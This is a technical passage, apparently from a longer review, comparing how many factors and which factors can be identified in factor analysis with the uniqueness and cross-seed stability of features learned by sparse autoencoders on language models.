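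Their approach depends on how the eigenvalues change as one adds more stocks. Suppose that a single factor, such as the state of the whole market, has a loading of 0.5 on every stock, and that each stock also varies independently with a variance of 0.75. With $p$ stocks, the largest eigenvalue of the population covariance matrix is $0.25p + 0.75$, which is about 26 for 100 stocks and 251 for 1,000. All the other eigenvalues stay at 0.75. Another factor that has the same loading but affects only ten stocks can't raise any eigenvalue by more than 2.5, however many other stocks there are.

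In general, if $r$ factors influence a substantial share of the variables, the $r$ largest population eigenvalues grow without limit as variables are added, while the next one stays bounded. This gives "factor" a precise meaning that excludes small influences on a handful of variables. The definition also allows the leftover parts of different variables to be weakly correlated, which the psychologists' common factor model does not.

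Researchers can't simply look at which eigenvalues grow, because in a sample all the nonzero ones do. Bai and Ng therefore use a penalty, as AIC and BIC do. For $p$ variables observed over $T$ periods, one of their criteria is to choose the $k$ that minimises

$$\ln V(k) + k\,\frac{p+T}{pT}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{pT}{p+T}\right)$$

where $V(k)$ is the average squared residual after fitting $k$ factors. With 100 stocks and 60 months, the penalty is about 0.097 per factor, so an extra factor has to reduce the residual variance by about 9% to be worth including.

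The method depends on how fast the penalty shrinks as the data grow. Leaving out a real factor raises the residual variance by an amount that doesn't disappear with more data, so a penalty that shrinks to zero will eventually be too small to exclude that factor. Adding a spurious factor reduces the residual variance only by fitting noise, and this reduction shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\min(p, T)$. A penalty that shrinks more slowly than that will eventually exclude every spurious factor. Bai and Ng prove that if the penalty meets both conditions, the estimate is consistent, meaning that the probability of choosing exactly $r$ factors approaches 1 as $p$ and $T$ grow.

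They also simulated 1,000 data sets in each condition, with a maximum of eight factors. The table gives the average number of factors chosen by the criterion above and by versions of AIC and BIC whose penalties depend only on the number of periods.

| True number | Variables | Periods | Bai and Ng | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 1.00 | 8.00 | 2.41 |
| 3 | 100 | 60 | 3.00 | 8.00 | 3.54 |
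| 5 | 100 | 60 | 4.99 | 8.00 | 5.07 |
| 5 | 60 | 1,000 | 5.00 | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| 5 | 10 | 100 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 8.00 |

The new criterion is almost perfect in the first four rows, whereas AIC always chooses the maximum. All three fail with only ten variables, which is about the size of many psychological data sets. Bai and Ng found their preferred criteria precise when there were at least 40 variables and 40 periods.

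These results seriously challenge the claim that there is no true number. They don't contradict Cattell and Humphreys, though, because Bai and Ng count only the strong factors and leave everything else in the residual. Stock prices, for example, could have exactly three strong factors and infinitely many small influences. Bai and Ng also assume that the number of factors stays the same as the data set grows, though econometricians have since extended the method to cases where it increases.

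The definition also assumes a way of adding variables. This is fairly natural for stocks, since there are always more companies, but less clear for a personality questionnaire. A narrow trait such as punctuality would count as a factor if a fixed share of the new items were about it, but not if psychologists kept adding items about every aspect of personality equally, because its share of the items would then shrink. The true number is therefore definite only once someone has specified what the larger data set would contain.

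The mathematical guarantee is also weaker for factors of moderate strength. Onatski (2013), in *Asymptotic Analysis of the Squared Estimation Error in Misspecified Factor Models*, studies factors whose total influence stays limited as the data grow. Onatski shows that keeping the true number of factors does not necessarily give the most accurate estimate of the common part of the data, which is the part due to the factors.

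For example, when there are as many variables as periods and the noise is independent with variance 1, Onatski's formulas give two thresholds for a factor's strength, meaning the sum of its squared loadings. If the strength is below 1, the factor can't be seen in the eigenvalues, because the largest ones are the same as for pure noise. If it is between 1 and 3, the factor produces a larger eigenvalue, but its loadings and values are estimated so poorly that including it makes the reconstruction of the common part worse. Including a factor improves the reconstruction only if its strength is above 3.

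Onatski used the method to compare two-factor and three-factor models of stock returns. The third factor made the estimate of the common part more accurate for monthly data from 1989 to 2000, but less accurate for 2001 to 2012. Onatski suggests that the signal had become weaker relative to the noise, which would change the number of factors worth estimating even if the number of real influences had stayed the same.

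## Can the same data be explained equally well by different features?

In factor analysis, two analysts can agree on the number of factors and still disagree about what the factors are. Given the same test scores, one might report a verbal factor and a spatial factor, while the other reports a general ability plus a tendency to do better on spatial than on verbal tests. Both models can fit the correlations equally well, so testing more people would not help choose between them. Sparse autoencoders can avoid this ambiguity, but only under certain conditions, and most of the theorems showing this take the number of features as given.

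### Turning the factors

In the common factor model, a person's scores are $\Lambda\boldsymbol{\xi}$ plus a unique part. Let $T$ be a rotation matrix, which turns the axes without stretching them, so that $TT' = I$. Then

$$(\Lambda T)(T'\boldsymbol{\xi}) = \Lambda\boldsymbol{\xi}$$

The loadings $\Lambda T$ and the factors $T'\boldsymbol{\xi}$ therefore produce exactly the same scores as the original loadings and factors. If the original factors are uncorrelated and have variance 1, so are the new ones, and the model also implies the same covariances:

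$$(\Lambda T)(\Lambda T)' + \Psi = \Lambda\Lambda' + \Psi = \Sigma$$

This is rotational indeterminacy. The table shows it for four invented tests, each loading 0.8 on one of two factors. The last two columns give the loadings after rotating the factors by 45 degrees.

| Test | Verbal | Spatial | General | Spatial over verbal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
| Grammar | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
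| Jigsaws | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Maps | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

With the original factors, vocabulary and grammar correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. With the new ones, each factor contributes 0.32, which again adds up to 0.64. Vocabulary and jigsaws are uncorrelated in both versions, since the new factors' contributions of 0.32 and −0.32 cancel. The unique variance of each test stays at 0.36. Turning the factors by any other angle would give the same results. There is one free angle with two factors and there are 45 with ten. Allowing correlated factors gives still more freedom, because $T$ can then stretch and skew the axes.

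A turn changes what the factors are but leaves their number alone, so factor analysts can treat the two questions separately.

A neuron that responds to unrelated things is not by itself evidence of superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that a network can represent its features along perpendicular directions that are rotated away from the neurons' axes. Each neuron then responds to several features, even though the network has no more features than dimensions.

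Even after the analyst has fixed the loadings, each person's factor scores remain ambiguous. Psychologists call this factor score indeterminacy. The four tests give four numbers per person, but the model has six unknowns per person: two factors and four unique parts. In the example, the tests account for about 78% of the variance of the verbal factor, so two sets of verbal scores could both satisfy the model perfectly and yet correlate at only 0.56.

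### Simple structure and varimax

Louis Leon Thurstone, the psychologist who developed factor analysis with several factors, proposed in 1935 choosing the rotation with the fewest nonzero loadings. He called the result simple structure. In the table, the verbal and spatial factors have simple structure because half of their loadings are zero, while the general factor and the contrast have no zero loadings.

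Thurstone rotated factors by hand and checked the result on diagrams, one for each pair of factors. In a good solution, most points lay near the origin or along two streaks running out from it, with few in between. He thought streaks in every diagram were good assurance that the solution was unique, but he could not prove it, and he recalled "a storm of protest from the statisticians". He warned that no placement of the axes would be convincing if the points filled a circle evenly.

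In 1958 Henry Kaiser, whose eigenvalue rule came two years later, published a formula that a computer could maximise. Varimax looks for the rotation that makes the squared loadings on each factor as unequal as possible:

$$v = \sum_{j=1}^{m}\left[\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\lambda_{ij}^4 - \left(\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\lambda_{ij}^2\right)^2\right]$$

Here $\lambda_{ij}$ is the loading of test $i$ on factor $j$, so the bracket is the variance of the squared loadings in one column. For the verbal factor, the squared loadings are 0.64, 0.64, 0 and 0, which have a variance of 0.10. The spatial factor has the same variance, so $v$ is about 0.20. After the 45-degree turn, all the squared loadings are 0.32 and $v$ is zero. Varimax therefore returns the verbal and spatial factors.

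But varimax returns a set of axes for any data, even data with no preferred axes. In that case the axes are a convention, like measuring longitude from Greenwich, which is useful to share but which no survey of the Earth could show to be correct. The Earth's spin does single out the equator. To claim that a rotation rule has found real axes, an analyst needs an assumption about how the data arose that singles out one set of axes in the same way.

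### When the axes can be real

Rohe and Zeng (2020) supply such an assumption in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*. The standard objection to rotation goes back to 1956, when Theodore Anderson and Herman Rubin showed that all rotations fit equally well if the factors are Gaussian, meaning that people's values follow the bell curve. A Gaussian distribution is fully determined by its means and covariances, and a rotation leaves the covariances unchanged. Textbooks repeat this result but recommend rotation anyway because it makes factors easier to interpret.

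The objection depends on the Gaussian assumption. In 1860 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell showed that the joint distribution of independent variables looks the same from every angle only if the variables are Gaussian. When two independent Gaussian factors are plotted against each other, the points form a round cloud. If each factor is zero for most people and large for a few, the points form a cross, with arms along the two factors' axes. Rotating the axes away from the arms leaves the correlations unchanged, but the misalignment is visible in the plot.

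Rohe and Zeng prove that varimax finds the arms if the factors are independent and each has a kurtosis above 3. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a variable's deviation from its mean, divided by its squared variance. It is 3 for a Gaussian and higher for variables with rare, large values. Rohe and Zeng apply varimax to the values that people (or documents) have on the principal components. Given the whole population, it recovers the original factors except for their order and signs. With a finite sample, it gets closer to them as the sample grows.

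They also show that any variable that is zero more than five sixths of the time has a kurtosis above 3. For example, a feature present at a fixed strength on 1% of tokens has a kurtosis of about 98. Thurstone's streaks were therefore a check on whether the axes could be identified from the data, although he did not describe them that way.

Rohe and Zeng's main example is a table of 300,000 *New York Times* articles and the words they contain. After varimax, the streaks in the plots line up with the axes. They chose the number of factors with an older method, which looks for a gap in the plot of singular values (which play the role of eigenvalues here). They computed 50 components, removed twelve that were dominated by a few unusual articles, and kept eight because the gap came after the eighth remaining value. Varimax takes the number of factors as an input, and the theorem assumes that this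 number is right. Han (2022), in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, adds that the number of factors often grows with the data, and asks when varimax still works if it does.

Two of the assumptions fit language models poorly. First, features of text are rarely independent. For example, a passage in French is more likely than others to mention Paris. Second, varimax rotates $m$ axes within a space of $m$ dimensions, so it can never return more factors than dimensions, and superposition requires a different argument.

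### Points on lines

Suppose a layer represents each token with two numbers, and the network has two features that are never active together. Every activation vector then lies on one of two lines through the origin. An SAE with one latent along each line needs only one active latent per token. If its two directions were rotated by 45 degrees, the SAE could still reconstruct every vector, but it would need both latents for each. Selecting for sparsity, meaning fewer active latents, would therefore rule out the rotated version.

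This also works when there are more features than dimensions. With three features in a plane, and still only one active at a time, the points lie on three lines, and one can read off both the number of features and their directions.

When several features are active together, the points fill planes or higher-dimensional flat surfaces instead of lines. The features can still be recovered if the layer has enough dimensions. For example, tokens with features 1 and 2 lie in one plane, and tokens with features 1 and 3 lie in another. In a space of four or more dimensions, these planes normally meet only along the line of feature 1. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) bases its proof on this idea, matching the flat surfaces of two rival dictionaries and then intersecting them until only single directions remain.

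Their theorem concerns data of the form $\mathbf{y} = A\mathbf{a}$, where $A$ has $m$ columns, one for each feature direction, and at most $k$ of the numbers in $\mathbf{a}$ are nonzero. The directions must satisfy what is known as the spark condition:

$$A\mathbf{a}_1 = A\mathbf{a}_2 \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbf{a}_1 = \mathbf{a}_2 \quad \text{whenever } \mathbf{a}_1 \text{ and } \mathbf{a}_2 \text{ each have at most } k \text{ nonzero entries}$$

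In other words, no vector may have two different explanations that each use at most $k$ features. This holds if, in any set of $2k$ feature directions, none is a linear combination of the others. The layer therefore needs at least $2k$ dimensions when there are $2k$ or more features. The directions don't have to be orthogonal, and given enough dimensions, randomly chosen ones almost always meet this condition.

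The five-feature pentagon in the toy model of superposition passes for $k = 1$ but fails for $k = 2$, because two non-neighbouring features can together produce the same vector as the single feature between them. No amount of data could distinguish the two explanations on such a token.

### How much data, and how many features?

Besides the spark condition, the data must be sufficiently varied. If two features always occurred together in the same proportion, nobody could separate them. In *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*, Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006) proved that the dictionary is unique, apart from order and scale, if every possible combination of $k$ features occurs at least $k+1$ times, with no accidental alignments among the samples. Their proof also assumes that any alternative dictionary and its activities meet the same conditions. Hillar and Sommer removed that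 assumption, so their result applies to any alternative that reconstructs the data with at most $k$ active entries.

*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) then allowed for noise. The table shows how many samples suffice under each theorem, for a small case and a larger one.

| Theorem | Size of the rival dictionary | Samples: 20 features, 2 active | Samples: 1,000 features, 10 active |
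|---|---|---|---|
| Aharon and colleagues | same as the true one | 570 | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| Hillar and Sommer | same as the true one | 72,200 | 7 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Garfinkle and Hillar | same or larger (figures are for the same) | 3,820 | 2 × 10²⁷ |

The larger case is tiny by the standards of language models, yet its sample counts are far beyond any data set. They are so large because they come from counting combinations of features, and there are about 3 × 10²³ ways to choose ten features from 1,000. *Local identifiability of $l_1$-minimization dictionary learning* (2015) criticises the early conditions for requiring so many samples. But these sample counts are sufficient, not necessary. Hillar and Sommer report that computer experiments succeed with less data than their bounds require, and with random sampling they need only about as many samples as in the first row.

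Gribonval and Schnass (2009), in *Dictionary Identification*, reduced the number of samples required for $K$ features to roughly a constant times $K \log K$, which is about 7,000 times that constant for 1,000 features. Their guarantee is weaker because it is local. Small changes to the true dictionary make it worse, but a very different dictionary could still be better. The guarantee also covers only features that form a basis, so there must be exactly as many features as dimensions.

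Most of these theorems, then, settle which features there are only after the number is settled. Garfinkle and Hillar go further, because they let the rival dictionary have a different number of columns, $\bar{m}$. They prove that a dictionary with fewer than $m$ columns cannot rebuild all the data to within a small enough error. If it has slightly more, it must still contain at least

$$m - (r-1)(\bar{m} - m)$$

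of the true directions, up to the noise. Here $r$ is the number of combinations that include each feature, within a suitable set of combinations that the data cover well.

Suppose 100 features are arranged in a 10-by-10 grid, and the ten features in each row and in each column sometimes occur together. Each feature belongs to one row and one column, so $r$ is 2. A dictionary with 110 columns that fits the data must contain at least 90 of the 100 true directions, and one with 150 must contain at least 50. One with 200 is not guaranteed to contain any.

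In this setting the number of features is identifiable. The smallest dictionary that rebuilds every vector with $k$ active entries has exactly $m$ columns, so a researcher could find $m$ by widening the dictionary step by step. But the researcher has to know $k$ and the size of the noise. If $k$ were as large as the dimension of the layer, any set of directions that formed a basis would rebuild everything, and the count would equal the dimension. Allowing for too much noise also lowers the count. Garfinkle and Hillar give an example in which one direction, halfway between two perpendicular features of length 1, can replace both if the permitted error is at least 0.71.

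For a language model, nobody knows the right $k$, and it probably varies from token to token. The residual of an SAE may also contain features that the dictionary missed, as well as noise. Even with the right settings, checking the spark condition is computationally hard in general, and Garfinkle and Hillar know of no efficient way to confirm that a given dictionary is unique.

### What the theory says about SAEs

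The uniqueness theorems concern the best possible dictionary with the best possible activities. An SAE, however, computes its activities in a single pass through a simple encoder, and gradual training may not find the best dictionary. Since 2025, several groups have studied SAEs directly.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, start from known features, combine them as in the toy models, and work out the weights that minimise an SAE's reconstruction error. They use a simplified SAE with no offsets or sparsity penalty, whose encoder is the transpose of its decoder. If it has at least as many latents as features, and the features overlap in certain regular patterns, an optimal SAE has exactly the true directions.

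The SAE can still report the wrong feature strengths. In one example, features 2 and 3 point in opposite directions with strengths 1.0 and 0.8, while feature 1 has its own dimension and strength 0.5. Features 2 and 3 mostly cancel, so the SAE returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0 for features 1, 2 and 3, and feature 1 appears strongest even though feature 2 is. In another example, three features lie 120 degrees apart with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the SAE reports only the first, at 0.3. A better encoder would not obviously help, because a weak feature 2 can produce the same vector of length 0.2 as strong features 2 and 3 that mostly cancel.

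These errors disappear when features are extremely sparse, with at most one active at a time. Cui and colleagues prove that an optimal SAE can then recover the true features if its width is at least the number of true features, and that this is the only optimum when the two are equal. For a wider SAE, the true features plus some unused latents are one optimum, but the theorem does not exclude others.

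Language models are far from this case. Even when each feature is very rare, many can be active together. If a million features are each present on one token in 10,000, an average token has 100 of them. The theorem also requires all feature directions to be at least 90 degrees apart. A space of $n$ dimensions can hold at most $2n$ such directions, so the theorem doesn't cover the heavy superposition that researchers assume when they train dictionaries many times wider than the layer. For less sparse features, Cui and colleagues propose giving less weight in the reconstruction error to dimensions that mix many features, which made the latents easier to interpret in their experiments.

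An optimum is of little use if training doesn't reach it. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) analyses a training algorithm that, instead of penalising activity, adjusts each latent's offset so that the latent becomes neither too active nor dead. The paper proves that if the data really are sparse, non-negative mixtures of a fixed list of features, and some further conditions hold, the algorithm recovers the whole list, even when there are more features than dimensions. It also tests a practical version on language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Because the true features of these models are unknown, the test can show that the method reconstructs well and gives consistent results, but not that the list is complete.

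Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, define identifiability without referring to true features. They call an SAE identifiable if two training runs on unlimited data would give nearly the same directions and activities, apart from order and sign. This is a weaker property than finding the true features, since both runs could give the same distorted list. But if the two runs give different features, at least one set is wrong.

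They first prove that stable directions are not enough. For some dictionaries, whatever encoder one uses, another encoder achieves the same accuracy with different latents active on some inputs. This resembles factor score indeterminacy, where fixed loadings still leave people's factor values open. The remedy is a condition on how much the directions of co-occurring latents overlap. For any activities $\mathbf{z}$ on a relevant set of latents, the rebuilt vector must have nearly the same length as $\mathbf{z}$:

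$$\Bigl|\,\|D\mathbf{z}\|^2 - \|\mathbf{z}\|^2\,\Bigr| \le \delta\,\|\mathbf{z}\|^2$$

Here $D$ is the matrix of directions, and $\delta$ is small if the latents are nearly perpendicular. Checking every combination of latents would be impossible, so Nelson and colleagues require this only for the latents active on any two inputs that occur. Suppose two SAEs satisfy this condition and rebuild almost every input closely, and the inputs activate sufficiently varied combinations of latents. Then the SAEs' dictionaries and activities must be nearly the same. The theorem matches the latents of the two SAEs one to one, so it applies only to SAEs of the same width, and a narrow SAE and a wide one could each be identifiable and still give different lists of features.

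Nelson and colleagues then made three successive changes to the standard TopK design, which keeps only the $k$ largest activities. They allowed negative activities, added a penalty for overlap among co-occurring latents, and replaced the one-step encoder with a five-step one. The table compares pairs of SAEs that differ only in their seed, the random starting point of training. "Directions" is the average cosine between matched directions, ignoring sign, and "active sets" is the number of latents active in both SAEs divided by the number active in either. In both columns, 1 means perfect agreement.

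| Design | Artificial data: directions | Artificial data: active sets | Pythia-160M: directions | Pythia-160M: active sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| With negative activities | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| With overlap penalty as well | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| With five-step encoder as well | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

On artificial data, the full redesign is almost perfectly stable. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, it is slightly less stable than the ordinary TopK design. Nelson and colleagues think the remaining obstacle is training, since the redesign had the lowest reconstruction error of the four designs. But its error on Pythia was 0.148, compared with 0.001 on the artificial data, and the theorem guarantees close agreement only when the error is small. The artificial data was also generated from exactly 4,096 sparse features, and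 the SAEs had the same number of latents. No one knows whether Pythia's activation vectors are also made up of sparse features, or how many latents an SAE would need to match them.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, asks which lists of features could be optimal, without assuming anything about how the data arose. The analysis keeps the usual penalty on activity but idealizes the problem by placing no restriction on the encoder. Roughly, a list is stable if switching one feature off leaves the others free to vary over their full range. Independent sparse features meet this condition. Mutually exclusive categories, such as mammals and fish, also meet it, whatever their directions, provided that no more than half of all tokens fall into any of them.

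Dorrell shows that an optimal dictionary can't contain two features if one occurs only when the other is present. Suppose a network represents "animal" and "dog" along separate directions, with both active whenever the text mentions a dog. When "animal" is off, "dog" is always off too, so it can't vary freely. An optimal dictionary will describe the same data in another way, for instance with one latent for dogs and another for other animals. This is one reason why latents split as dictionaries get wider. So even an SAE that found the best possible solution could get the features wrong if the network organises its concepts in a hierarchy.

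The list of features also depends on the text. Dorrell finds that real SAEs satisfy the optimality conditions on their training data and increasingly violate them on data less similar to it.

The theory is simpler for very wide dictionaries. For $N$ activation vectors and at least $N(N+1)/2$ latents, Dorrell can rewrite the problem in a convex form, so training cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. This is impractical, since 1,000 vectors would take 500,500 latents. In this limit the dictionary has a separate latent for each direction in which data occur, so the number of latents in use depends on how many different directions the sample contains.

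## Do separately trained dictionaries find the same features?

Researchers can test whether SAEs find a unique set of features by training two on the same activation vectors with different random seeds. If the data determined one list of features and training always reached it, the two dictionaries would be identical apart from the order of their latents. In published comparisons, two dictionaries share anywhere from under a third to 94% of their latents. The overlap depends on the SAE's design and width, the length of training, and how similar two directions must be to count as the same.

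### Matching the latents

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of one feedforward block of Pythia-160M. Both runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the initial weights differed. Because latents have no fixed order, latent 12 in one SAE might correspond to latent 9,000 in the other. They therefore used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each latent with exactly one latent in the other SAE to maximize the pairs' average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder's detection weights and once on the decoder's directions. They counted a latent as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

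By this standard, the two SAEs share 42% of their latents. Two SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, share only 30%. An earlier blog post about the Pythia experiment by EleutherAI, the research group Paulo and Belrose belong to, gave 53% under the same definition.

A cosine of 0.7, or an angle of about 46 degrees, is well above what chance would usually produce in 768 dimensions, where even the closest of 32,768 random directions would usually have a cosine below 0.2. When Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) randomly rotated one of their dictionaries in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, none of the resulting pairs reached 0.7. EleutherAI chose this threshold because it excludes over 99% of the latents that get different partners from the encoder and decoder matchings.

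Studies also measure overlap differently. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three measures for the same dictionaries: the average cosine between each latent and its nearest counterpart, the share of latents for which that cosine exceeds 0.7, and the share that meet Paulo and Belrose's stricter criterion. The average can be high even when many latents have no close counterpart. If 60% of latents had a cosine of 0.95 and the rest had 0.55, the average would be 0.79, but 40% would fall below the 0.7 threshold.

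Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. With nine in total, about 35% of an SAE's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same independent 42% chance of turning up in another run, only about 1% (0.58⁸) would be missing from all eight. Latents must therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to recur. The share found only once fell slowly as the researchers added seeds, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline best. (Overlap of this kind is also a possible basis for estimating how many features nobody has found yet.)

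Some of the unmatched latents are easy to interpret. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each latent, then tested how accurately the description predicted when the latent was active. Guessing would score 0.5. Latents that recurred in more SAEs scored higher on average, but one unmatched latent, for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, scored 0.87. Its assigned partner had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to fragments of words.

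### Stable and unstable latents

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on layer 7 of GPT-2 to measure how often each latent recurs. For every latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other SAEs.

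That average is the share of latents we would expect to find in a single other SAE, so it is the figure to compare with Paulo and Belrose's 42%. The two studies used different models, and Gerasimov and colleagues used narrower dictionaries and compared only decoder directions. They also let several latents match the same counterpart, but this made little difference, since one-to-one matching selected almost the same latents.

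They call a latent stable if it recurs in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it recurs in at most 5%. About half of the latents were stable and about a tenth were unstable. To see how much each group matters, they removed random latents from each and measured how well the remaining latents could rebuild the activation vectors. Unstable latents are active on fewer tokens (0.18%, compared with 0.44% for stable ones), so they removed four unstable latents for each stable one, which more than made up for the difference. Removing stable latents still damaged the reconstruction far more, and it also damaged GPT-2's predictions more when they put the reconstruction back into the model.

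Unstable latents tend to respond to spelling patterns, such as a word starting with "Tro". The word "substring" appears in 39% of their automatically generated descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents. Stable latents more often respond to phrases and meanings, such as "no longer" and similar expressions.

### The same subspace with different axes

A latent might fail to recur because it is noise, or because each run divides the same region of activation space differently. To look for shared regions, Gerasimov and colleagues found the subspace that contained most of the directions of one SAE's unstable latents. Its effective dimension, which gives less weight to dimensions that contribute little, was about 450 to 500 out of 768, compared with about 620 for an equally large set of stable latents.

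The subspace from one SAE captured a second SAE's unstable latents nearly as well as the second SAE's own subspace did. This is stronger evidence than overlap between the two subspaces alone, because even a random 450-dimensional subspace would capture 59% of a typical vector's squared length.

The result resembles rotational indeterminacy in factor analysis, but only in part of the space. A factor analyst can replace a verbal and a spatial factor with a general factor and a contrast between the two, because both pairs span the same plane. Similarly, different SAEs seem to learn different axes for a shared subspace, while their stable latents point in the same directions in every run. The axes need not fit equally well for this to happen, since training only weakly favors one set over another when the differences in fit are small.

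Sparsity usually rules out such alternatives, but the uniqueness theorems depend on a spark condition, which fails when features are crowded into a small subspace. In a plane, for example, any three directions are linearly dependent.

To test whether this could produce unstable latents, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in unrestricted directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Each data point was the sum of eight randomly chosen features. SAEs trained from different seeds almost always recovered the 80 unrestricted features. Latents for the other 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time and matched the true features poorly, although the subspace they spanned was more similar across runs than expected by chance.

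Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered the 20 features from data points on which exactly one unstable latent was active. They subtracted the contribution of the stable latents and sorted what was left into 20 clusters. This method requires knowing the number of features in advance, and nobody knows that number for a language model. The researchers also caution that they have shown one way instability can arise, which may not account for every unstable latent.

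Language models may have such regions because some concepts have several dimensions, as Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*. In Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, the activation vectors for the days of the week form a loop. Suppose that the loop is a circle in a plane. One SAE could describe it with four latents, two pointing in opposite directions along each dimension, since a latent's activity can't be negative. Another could use the same four directions rotated by 30 degrees, and a third could use seven latents, one for each day. All three could reconstruct the circle, so SAEs trained with different seeds could give different but equally valid descriptions. A researcher could therefore count one concept, two dimensions, or either four or seven latents.

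Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five designs on Llama and found that they spread concepts such as calendar years over many overlapping latents. Most of the SAEs had some latents for the last digit of the year, which activated on every tenth year, and others for the decade. Shi and colleagues report that when Bhalla and colleagues compared dictionaries, the directions agreed only weakly overall but better within individual concepts.

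Lim and colleagues found that latents with many close neighbours recurred more often than isolated ones. They had expected the opposite, because a crowded region should leave more freedom to choose axes. They could have been matching the wrong neighbours, which is easy in a small subspace such as a plane, where a quarter of all directions are within 0.7 of any given one. But the matched latents were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best matches. The result is compatible with this account, since latents can have close neighbours without being confined to a small subspace, but it means that crowding by itself is not a sign of instability.

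### How to make dictionaries agree

Some SAEs agree much more than those of Paulo and Belrose. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Patrick Leask and others in which 94% of the latents in one SAE had a counterpart in another, again with a threshold of 0.7. Those SAEs had only 3,072 latents. Paulo and Belrose note that such results came from narrower dictionaries and from ReLU SAEs, which penalise activity instead of fixing the number of active latents. (This is the L1 penalty in the table.)

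Gerasimov and colleagues compared several dictionary designs on the same layer of GPT-2, all with 16,384 latents. JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold, and HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of $k$.

| Design | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81% | 0.3% |
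| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62% | 3.4% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 72% | 2.8% |

At about 60 active latents, the L1 design is much more stable than TopK but reconstructs less well. Worse reconstruction doesn't fully explain its stability, because the L1 SAE with 91 active latents explains nearly as much variance as the TopK SAE with 32 and is still more stable. However, it needs almost three times as many active latents.

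Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, found the opposite ranking. Their TopK SAEs reached an average cosine of about 0.80 across seeds on a language model, and they argue that this makes consistency an achievable goal. On artificial data with 16 features in eight dimensions, with the width and $k$ set to their true values, the average cosine with the true directions was 0.97 for TopK and 0.63 for the L1 design. Nobody has resolved which design is more stable, though different numbers of dead latents may explain part of the disagreement.

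Longer training improves agreement up to a point. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setup, the share of unstable latents fell early in training and levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens. Raising $k$ reduces agreement. In Lim and colleagues' SAEs for Pythia-70M, the share of latents that recurred in both of two other runs was 64% at $k = 64$ but only 3% at $k = 256$. With 256 active latents in a layer of 512 dimensions, sparsity does little to narrow the possible solutions. Most latents in those SAEs were also rarely or never active.

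The effect of width is less consistent. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in wider dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same at layer 7 of Pythia-160M, where the share of unstable features rose from 6% to 47% as the width went from 16,384 to 65,536. At layer 4 of GPT-2, however, that share fell from 22% to 9%.

Other methods restrict the solutions that training can reach. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a design by Sophie Wang and others that improves consistency by ordering the latents, so that the first ones must rebuild the vector as well as they can without the later ones. In 2025, Thomas Fel and others introduced archetypal SAEs, which restrict each direction to a mixture of representative data points, and reported that this made the dictionaries more stable.

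*Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) shows that the archetypal result came from starting both runs with the same directions, which made them agree perfectly before training. When started from different random directions, archetypal SAEs converged more slowly than ordinary TopK SAEs. After 50 million tokens, the average distance from a latent to its nearest counterpart (one minus cosine similarity) was 0.35 for archetypal SAEs and 0.17 for ordinary ones. Ordinary SAEs also agreed better than archetypal ones when the runs of each kind shared a starting point.

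Brzozowski and Chung also found a problem with using cosines on raw activation vectors. These vectors share a large component, so directions near their average look alike even if they otherwise differ. Subtracting the mean reduced the average cosine among the representative points for Pythia-160M from 0.36 to almost zero.

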